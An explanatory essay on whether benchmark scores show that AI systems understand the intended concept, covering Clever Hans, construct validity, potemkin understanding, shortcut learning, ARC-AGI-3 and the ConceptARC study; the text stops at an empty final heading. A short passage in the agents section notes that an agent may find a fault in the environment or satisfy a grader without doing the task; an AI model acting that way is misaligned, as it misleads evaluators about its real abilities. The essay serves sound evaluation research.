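# Do high benchmark scores show that an AI agent understands the intended concept?

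## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a system does on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and readers of the results often take a high score as a sign of some general ability, such as reasoning or common sense. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 Science News article by Ananya, gives the example of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history. Although its name includes "understanding", MMLU measures how many questions a system answers correctly. In the same article, Yanai Elazar, a language-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says that a high score on a dataset shows only that the model performs well on that dataset.

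Most people who quote a benchmark score want to conclude something about what the system understands. Psychologists in Berlin were tempted to draw the same kind of conclusion about a horse, Clever Hans, in 1904.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by a Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years instructing him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. He listed the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, gave the date of any day, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the book-length account of the case, reports that experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

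Hans also answered strangers, sometimes when his owner was away, which counted against the obvious suspicion of a trick. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, two zoologists and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse over two days. They agreed unanimously that nobody was giving him deliberate signals, and they also ruled out every kind of unintended signal then known. The group recommended further study and did not claim that Hans could think, but many people took its findings to mean that he could.

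Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's, carried out most of that study in October and November. He mainly varied who knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that the questioner could see the card and sometimes so that only the horse could. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody knew it, he was right in 8% of 49 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst repeated each of the same 31 sums immediately, this time with the answer known to the questioners, and Hans got 29 right.

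So the horse was getting help from the people around him, and the next step was to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the cue. After asking a question, a person bent forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the person's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners were unaware of both movements.

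Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans would even begin tapping without being asked a question whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. The horse was unusually good at noticing movements too small for most people to see, and he had learned to attend to them because food followed. His correct answers were evidence of this skill rather than the one his admirers had credited him with.

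Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for that person and played pranks. This explanation protected the claim that the horse could think only by not letting the most informative test count against it.

### The inference from score to concept

The designers of a test usually have something in mind that a solver should need: a rule, an abstraction or a skill. Call this the intended concept. The reasoning that carries people from a score to a claim about understanding then has three steps:

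1. The agent scored well on the test.
2. Only a system with the intended concept would be likely to score well.
3. So the agent probably has the intended concept.

The first premise is usually a matter of record. Nobody disputed, for example, that Hans had tapped nine and then ten. The third step follows reasonably well if the second premise is true, unless it was very unlikely from the start that the agent had the concept. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

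Premise 2 is mostly a claim about systems other than the one tested, namely how a system without the concept would have done. More successes of the same kind therefore do not support it. Thousands of spectators watched Hans answer correctly over many months, but a horse that watched people's heads could have given every one of those answers as easily as a horse that could add.

The claim that a high score shows understanding also has to hold against every rival explanation, including those nobody has thought of. The September group carefully ruled out deliberate signals, and the public then acted as if it had ruled out every other explanation. Stumpf later admitted that he had not expected the cue to be a movement. He had imagined that any involuntary signal would be some kind of faint nasal whisper, since he doubted that a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed.

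The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew on the case in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, argues that evaluators should design control experiments for other strategies that could have produced the same behaviour, and complains that AI researchers largely neglect to do so. It adds that tests designed for people, such as IQ tests and medical licensing exams, may measure what they should in humans and still mislead when an AI system takes them, because the system may be able to memorise answers, or piece them together from similar questions in its training data, on a scale no human could. Premise 2 can therefore be true for humans but false for an AI system taking the same test.

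One can put the strength of premise 2 as a ratio, the *diagnostic value* of a pass:

**Diagnostic value = P(pass given the concept) / P(pass without it)**

A benchmark's diagnostic value is the probability that a system with the intended concept passes, divided by the probability that a system without it passes. If this ratio is large, a pass is good reason to be more confident that the system has the concept. If it is close to one, a pass is hardly any evidence either way. Even a very difficult task has low diagnostic value if there is an easy way to pass it without the concept.

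When the questioner knew the total and stood in view, the horse Hans could have answered correctly either by adding or by reading the questioner's head movements, so a correct answer did not show which he was doing. When nobody knew the total, a horse that relied on head movements could be right only by luck. This test reduced the chance that a horse that couldn't add would pass, without making the sums harder or the marking stricter. Similarly, Pfungst gave little weight to a correct answer of three, because Hans tended to tap three in all sorts of circumstances.

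How strongly a pass supports the claim that a system has the intended concept depends on how much more likely a system is to pass with the concept than without it. The first probability is often fairly easy to judge, at least when the task is clear and within reach of anyone who has the concept. The second is harder because it depends on what else could lead to a pass, which a scoreboard doesn't show. Someone has to think of the alternatives and test them, or examine what the system did closely enough to see which one it used.

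### Testing agents

MMLU tests a model by marking its answers to questions. A test of an agent has more parts, because an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment and sees the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines terms for these parts.

The *model* is the trained AI system that produces text or chooses actions. The *harness* is the software around it, which feeds it observations, keeps its memory and gives it tools. As Anthropic points out, a score measures the two together, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

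The *grader* is the logic that decides whether the agent succeeded. It may be a short program, another AI model or a person. A grader can check what the agent wrote or the outcome it produced, and these can differ. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end a run by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

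Two kinds of record help to show how an agent got its score. A *replay* is a step-by-step record of the agent's observations and actions that a reviewer can play back. A *reasoning trace* is the text the model writes while deciding what to do, and is available only if the developer releases it. For example, a replay might show that an agent pressed a button on its fortieth turn. The trace may contain a reason for pressing it, but that may not be the real reason. Reviewing either record does not change the score.

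Because an agent can act, it has more ways to pass a benchmark without understanding the intended concept than a system that answers a single question. It can try different actions until one works. It may also find a fault in the environment, or a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

### The format of ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small video games, built to test whether an agent can make sense of something unfamiliar. The best models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later the top score was 99.9%, so it now matters what a high score shows.

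Each game, or "environment", takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. A person sees the grid as a picture, while a program receives it as a whole number from 0 to 15 for each cell, as ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The player has at most seven numbered actions, plus a reset, and many games offer fewer. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, a fifth is specific to the game (such as rotating or picking up an object), a sixth clicks on a chosen cell, and the seventh is an undo. Actions have different effects in different games, and the player has to discover them by trying. If clicking is available, the game does not show which cells will respond.

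Nobody tells the player the aim either. In official tests, the foundation's instructions to models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest covers the format of the reply. The agent has to discover what counts as winning in each game. The designers tried to make this possible without outside knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and draw only on basic ideas people already have about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished all of it without having seen it before.

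Each game is a series of levels. The design rules require at least six, though the paper's scoring formula is written for five. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, so that the player can learn the basic interaction without instructions. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers accept that an agent acting at random will sometimes get through the first level, so a win there has little diagnostic value. The score, RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), gives later levels more weight and compares the number of actions an agent used with a human baseline.

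Applied to this benchmark, premise 2 says that only a system that has worked out a game's rules and its goal would be likely to finish the levels in roughly as many actions as a person needs. The unfamiliar games and missing instructions are meant to make that true. They can do so only as long as the games really are new to the system playing them, and for that reason the foundation keeps most of them hidden:

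| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers what the format is like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Tests commercial models through their developers' servers, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | Decides the ARC Prize competition |

The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, with limited overlap in how they work. Anyone can access the public games, including people building agents. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that human players had made, without any understanding of the games. The official leaderboard excludes public-set scores.

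## What it means to understand a concept, as distinct from performing well

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *performance* from *competence*, which Hans's admirers confused. Performance is what a system does when someone tests it, and a benchmark usually reports it as a score. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability that the tester wants to find out about. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers comparing AI systems with people have neglected it.

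### Success without ability, and failure despite it

The original point of the distinction was that people often know more than they show. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, despite knowing the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

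An agent may fail a test because it doesn't understand the concept or because something else stops it from showing that it does. A test that removes the obstacle can help tell these cases apart. Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or only because they have clumsy hands. Psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. This is much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their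 failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

Firestone finds both patterns in image-recognition systems. Some of these systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which makes them seem to see very differently from people. When Firestone and a colleague restricted people to a fixed list too, the people agreed with the systems' choices more often than chance would predict. By contrast, other researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and the networks stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. Firestone concludes that this is a deep difference from people.

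Success can be just as misleading. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Because he only copies moves, his excellent games are no evidence that he can play chess.

A trick like Jones's makes a pass weaker evidence that the agent understands the concept, and an obstacle makes a failure weaker evidence that it doesn't. It isn't always clear which of the two is affecting a score. When the same model scores far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, the worse harness may have kept the model from using an ability it has, or the better one may have supplied part of that ability.

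### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call such a postulated attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct that people take them to measure.

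"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, there is nothing to dispute. Disputes begin when someone calls X a measure of proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If X measures ambition, for example, it should be related to students' career aims, and their palms should respond differently to a threat to their money than to a threat to their grades. Evidence for the anxiety interpretation therefore comes from results that the ambition interpretation does not predict.

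Two of the methods that Cronbach and Meehl recommend carry over easily to AI. One is to look at the effects of coaching. A test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. When developers train a model on tasks resembling a benchmark, we can likewise ask whether the model's other work improves too. The other method is to watch people take the test. A researcher who did this with a US Navy aptitude test, the Relative Movement Test, found that its single score combined two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

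AI researchers do much less of this work than psychologists would expect. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured what users wanted. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

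About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever source was easily available, which Bean and colleagues explain can narrow a test without anyone noticing. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review has limits, though, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, and it records what authors reported, which doesn't fully reflect how good their benchmarks were. Still, a benchmark can hardly show that a model can reason if its authors never define "reasoning".

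### Three accounts of understanding

Saying what "understanding" means is harder than it sounds, and philosophers and AI researchers have at least three different ideas of it.

On the *behavioural account*, understanding a concept means being able to respond correctly in every relevant case, including cases nobody tries. Block formulates a version for conversation, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

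The *internal-model account* judges understanding by how a system produces its answers. On this account, to understand something is to have a compact model of how it works, which the system can use to predict what will happen and what would happen if it intervened. Such a model of an environment is called a world model. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes understanding as predictive compression, and says the model can be tacit, like a practised person's feel for a situation, rather than a set of principles that can be stated. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this kind of understanding inside neural networks and distinguishes three levels. At the first, a network forms an internal feature that connects the varied appearances of one thing. At the second, it connects features into facts and keeps track as the facts change. At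 the third, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact "circuit" that links them.

The *human-concepts account* requires a system to use the concepts people use. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* applies this standard when it warns that language models may appear to understand language without understanding it "as humans do".

Two imaginary solvers show where the accounts disagree. In the first, invented by Block, a large team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible, and a machine stores them. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the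 intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who wrote it.

The second solver has to decide whether a dot lies inside a closed loop. People usually just look, but the solver draws a straight line from the dot to the edge of the picture and counts how many times the line crosses the loop. An odd number means inside and an even number means outside. This works for any closed loop that doesn't cross itself, but it isn't what most people mean by "inside".

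| Account | Does Block's machine understand? | Does the crossing-counter understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes | Yes, for closed loops |
| Internal-model | No, it only looks up stored lines | Yes, if it can also use the rule to work out what moving the dot would do |
| Human-concepts | No, although its replies look human | No |

Defenders of the behavioural account can answer Block that his machine couldn't exist. By Block's own rough estimate, it would need to store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Defenders can also amend the definition so that intelligence means giving sensible replies without such an explosion in the resources required. But as Block points out, this concedes that how a system produces its behaviour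 matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, which matters more when interpreting a benchmark score than it did for his argument. A table that can't be built can't pass a test, so correct behaviour across a huge and unpredictable range of cases is strong evidence of understanding, even if it isn't what understanding consists of. But a small table can be built, and can pass a test with few cases. The harness that replayed human moves on the public ARC-AGI-3 games was such a table, and it worked because there were so few games to store.

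The crossing-counter is evidence against the human-concepts account. Block makes a similar point by imagining Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information very differently from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". He thinks some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but that intelligence doesn't require any particular kind.

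However, the human-concepts account does contain a useful warning that a rule can match the human concept on every test item and still give different answers once conditions change. Test designers who think in human concepts may not think to check for this. For example, if someone opens a small gap in the loop, a person can see immediately that something inside could now get out, but the crossing-counter's answer depends on whether its line happens to go through the gap.

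### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, ICML 2025) explains why a short exam can be good evidence that a person understands a concept but poor evidence that a model does. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

They treat a concept, such as the haiku, as a rule for sorting things. Let *X* be the set of all the pieces of text that bear on the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each item in *X* as valid or invalid, and exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations. Call the set of those *F*<sub>h</sub>. A *keystone set* is then a minimal set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

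**If *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\***

Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a way that a person actually might would get at least one question in the keystone set *S* wrong. Keystone sets can be small because human misunderstandings are few and systematic. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give a wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct definition and a few good examples are therefore enough to reassure a teacher that a student understands the concept.

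A language model may have misunderstandings that no person has. If any pattern of right and wrong answers were possible, a system could pass every question in *S* and get everything else in *X* wrong, so passing the exam would no longer rule out a misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers a keystone set correctly without having the correct interpretation, and they call each question it then gets wrong a "potemkin". In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in such a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

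Their first procedure for finding potemkins tests whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether an example was a genuine instance of the concept, produce an instance that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an instance.

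The second procedure needs no human markers. If a model answers a question from MMLU correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a separate query. It also writes slightly wrong answers and grades those, in case it tends to mark everything correct. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. One model, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

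The researchers also measured incoherence by asking a model for either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately which one it had produced.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled some of their error rates so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. The table undoes the doubling.

| What the model had to do | Published rate | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
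| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Agree with its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the figures it gives for the seven models average 0.55.

A single definition may be too easy a test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several classification questions before testing the model on ten more. Models that had only given a correct definition got all ten right 19% of the time, and those that had also answered four extra questions correctly did so 40% of the time. These figures look worse than they are, because a model that got each question right 85% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

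Their claim that the automated procedure gives a lower bound also needs some care, because the procedure counts slips together with misunderstandings. They reason that any disagreement must reveal a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading, while wrong answers that the model grades as correct go uncounted. But a disagreement can also come from a slip, just as a person who knows the past tense of "swim" can say "swimmed".

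*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the paper's assumption about people, arguing that students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. The paper reports no human scores on its tasks, only its authors' judgement that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The LessWrong post also says the paper inflates its numbers by doubling them, but it overcorrects by also halving the rates for producing and editing examples, which were never doubled.

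The experiments measured only models, which is a serious weakness because the framework depends on a difference between how people and models go wrong. The lack of a human comparison matters less for the narrower conclusion that these models' correct definitions were weak evidence that they could use the concepts. Whatever people would have scored, the models failed to produce an example 40% of the time after defining a concept correctly. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

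Some philosophers accept the results but deny that the model's understanding is only a facade. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that there is "not *nothing* behind the facade", since the model could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake. People who can explain a concept can normally use it too, but a model can have one ability without the other. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise proposes that these systems acquire real but fragmented understanding, learning local regularities without a unifying picture, and adds that much human understanding is probably piecemeal too. On either view, we need to ask which abilities a model has and whether having one is a sign of having the others, rather than simply whether it understands.

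### Whether reliable success is enough

If an agent keeps fixing software faults correctly, an employer who only wants them fixed has little reason to care whether it has the concept of a fault. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar employer, who has no interest in wooden blocks but tests job applicants with them because the scores predict something useful. People who care only about performance also have a fair complaint about how sceptics argue. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a common pattern in which critics admit that language models do impressive things in practice, show that they fail on some theoretical or toy problem, and then discount the practical success, even though the model has still done the practical work.

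The deflationary view is right when future tasks are of the same kind as the test items. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source, whether or not it understands anything. Relying on a program to read X-rays like those in its test does not require assuming that it understands vision.

But hardly anyone wants an agent just to answer more benchmark items. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that generalizing from exam questions to other tasks requires assuming that the model has no potemkins, which is what is in doubt. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about people. A counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation where no one has measured how well the test predicts, and can do so only by relying on a general idea of what the test measures. "Reliable" therefore has to mean reliable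 outside the test, and the deflationist needs evidence of that as much as anyone. There is much more reason to expect a system to succeed in new cases if it has found the rule that governs them than if it matches stored cases.

### Four signs of understanding

When judging a benchmark, it makes sense to say that an agent understands a concept to the extent that it grasps the rule well enough to use it across the situations where the concept applies. The rule need not take the form a person would use. A score can't show this understanding directly, so evaluators have to look for signs of it.

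Suppose that a game contains locked doors, and that a door opens only when the player brings it a block of the same colour. An agent that understands this should show four things:

1. *Transfer to varied cases.* It can open doors in colours and layouts that it hasn't met before. *Why We Care About Understanding* treats this kind of transfer as evidence that a system has compressed what it knows, even when it can't put the principle into words.
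2. *Prediction.* Before it acts, it can tell that a blue block will not open a red door.
3. *Response to counterfactual changes.* If someone repaints the red door blue and leaves everything else alone, the agent fetches the blue block. If someone only moves the blocks around, it still fetches the right one. An agent that had learned to take the nearest block would go wrong in both cases whenever the nearest block was the wrong colour.
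4. *Correct explanation.* It can state the rule, and the rule it states accounts for what it did.

An agent can produce any one of these signs without understanding. A large enough lookup table can cover a lot of variation, and the potemkin results show that a correct explanation may be weak evidence of understanding unless someone also checks whether the model can apply it. Producing all four signs without understanding is much harder, especially on cases that the agent's developers could not have prepared for. The absence of a sign is weaker evidence because, as Firestone argues, the agent may know the rule but have a poor memory or no way to report what it expects.

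But explanation, unlike the others, can reveal a rule that nobody thought to test for. When researchers asked models to state the rules they used on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around simple concepts, they found that some correct answers were based on rules the designers had not intended.

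## Correct answers reached by unintended rules

A *shortcut* is a way of solving test items without using the intended concept, and it fails in cases where the concept would still work. Clever Hans's habit of watching people's heads was one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected examples from across AI and argued that they were symptoms of a single problem.

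Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by location instead of shape. A network that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller than the stars. As long as the shapes in the test pictures have the same locations and sizes as in the training pictures, even a perfect score can't show which rule a network has learned.

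Shortcuts in real applications can be harder to spot. One system seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and used this to predict pneumonia, which was more common at some hospitals than at others.

The network in the first example used a shortcut. It sorted the pictures, as its designers had asked, but by a rule they had not intended. A shortcut differs from an ordinary error, in which a system's rule doesn't fit the examples or the system applies a good rule badly. It also differs from an exploit, in which a system gets credit from the environment or the grader without doing the task.

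The same answer can come from a shortcut or from relevant knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a model that sees the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, but not the question. The model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. The toolkit therefore reports a shortcut only if a model picks the right option without seeing the question and fails to guess what the question was.

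### The ConceptARC study

The most detailed study of unintended rules in reasoning models used puzzles related to ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which is not interactive. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

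*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that solve such puzzles use the abstractions the designers intended. The study used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks.

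The researchers tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each model the puzzles as images and as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for the colour of each cell. In some conditions the models could also write and run Python code. Every answer had to include the finished grid and a rule in words. For comparison, the team used unpublished data from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and described their rules.

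A grid counted as right only if every cell was right. The researchers then read the rules and sorted them into three classes:

- *Correct-intended*: the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the intended concept.
- *Correct-unintended*: the rule fits the demonstrations but does not capture the intended concept.
- *Incorrect*: the rule does not fit the demonstrations.

"Correct" in these labels describes how well a rule fits the demonstrations, not whether the final grid was right. A rule can fit every demonstration but fail on the test grid, or succeed there by luck without fitting the demonstrations.

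In one task, the transformation removes the top and bottom objects from a grid of several. A human participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by lower colour number, and remove the first two. In the demonstrations, those two shapes happened to be the top and bottom ones. But the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, and renumbering them would not change the puzzle. Beger and colleagues classed Gemini's rule as correct-unintended. o3 proposed deleting every object of the smallest size, which they classed as incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

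Gemini's rule produced a wrong grid, so the problem showed up in the ordinary score. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and choose the one with the second-smallest number, or the only one if there was just one. Gemini's rule was very similar. Neither rule refers to the middle, but both gave the right answer and earned full credit, so the ordinary score did not reveal the problem.

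More test grids do not always expose an unintended rule. In one group of tasks, shapes overlap as if stacked, and the solver has to identify the bottom one. For one of these tasks, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule would have worked on all of the task's test grids, but it would fail on a very similar stack whose bottom shape was not the sparsest.

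### What the scores missed

With text input, Python tools and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, but 19% for Claude and 7% for people. For o3, 21% of correct grids came with unintended rules, and another 6% came with incorrect rules, which did not fit the demonstrations.

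Counting intended rules across all 480 tasks, including those where the grid was wrong, changes the results again. The researchers report these totals for images, and the totals for text can be calculated from the shares they publish.

| Model | Input | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
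| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On text tasks, o3 beat Claude by about 20 points, yet the two models stated the intended rule equally often. o3 scored higher because it applied its rules more accurately and found unintended rules that happened to work. Someone judging by the scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 grasped the concepts better.

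With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understated how often they had found the concept. Low scores partly reflected poor vision. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place, so a model could recognise that the top object should be removed and still produce the wrong grid. Python helped because it let the models use image-processing software. At medium effort, it raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%.

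The same data give a rough estimate of how strongly a correct grid indicates that the model used the intended rule. On text, o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule (264 of 275 tasks) and 49% of the time when it stated some other rule (99 of 202). A correct grid was therefore only about twice as likely with the intended rule as without it. For Claude and Gemini, the ratio was closer to three. For o3, knowing that a grid was correct would raise the probability that the model had stated the intended rule from 58% to 73%. This estimate assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases they checked.

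Sorting rules takes judgement, so four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules to measure their consistency. On average, two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This is consistent enough to support the large differences between people and models, but small differences between models could depend on who did the sorting.

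The team also ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, using text and no tools. The overall percentages barely changed between runs, but the rules for individual tasks did. o3 was right all three times or wrong all three times on 81% of the tasks, while its rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54%. So a model may keep getting a puzzle right while describing the solution in different ways, and a single run is weak evidence about whether it understands a particular concept.

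In an appendix, Beger and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, with the usual ten digits and then with symbols such as "!" and "?" in their place. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the model's accuracy was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has made models depend too much on the usual digits. The drop could also occur because rows of punctuation are harder for models to read, whatever rule they use. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help to separate these explanations. In either case, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without digits, so numerical shortcuts can't account for most of its score on that benchmark.

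### Objections to the study

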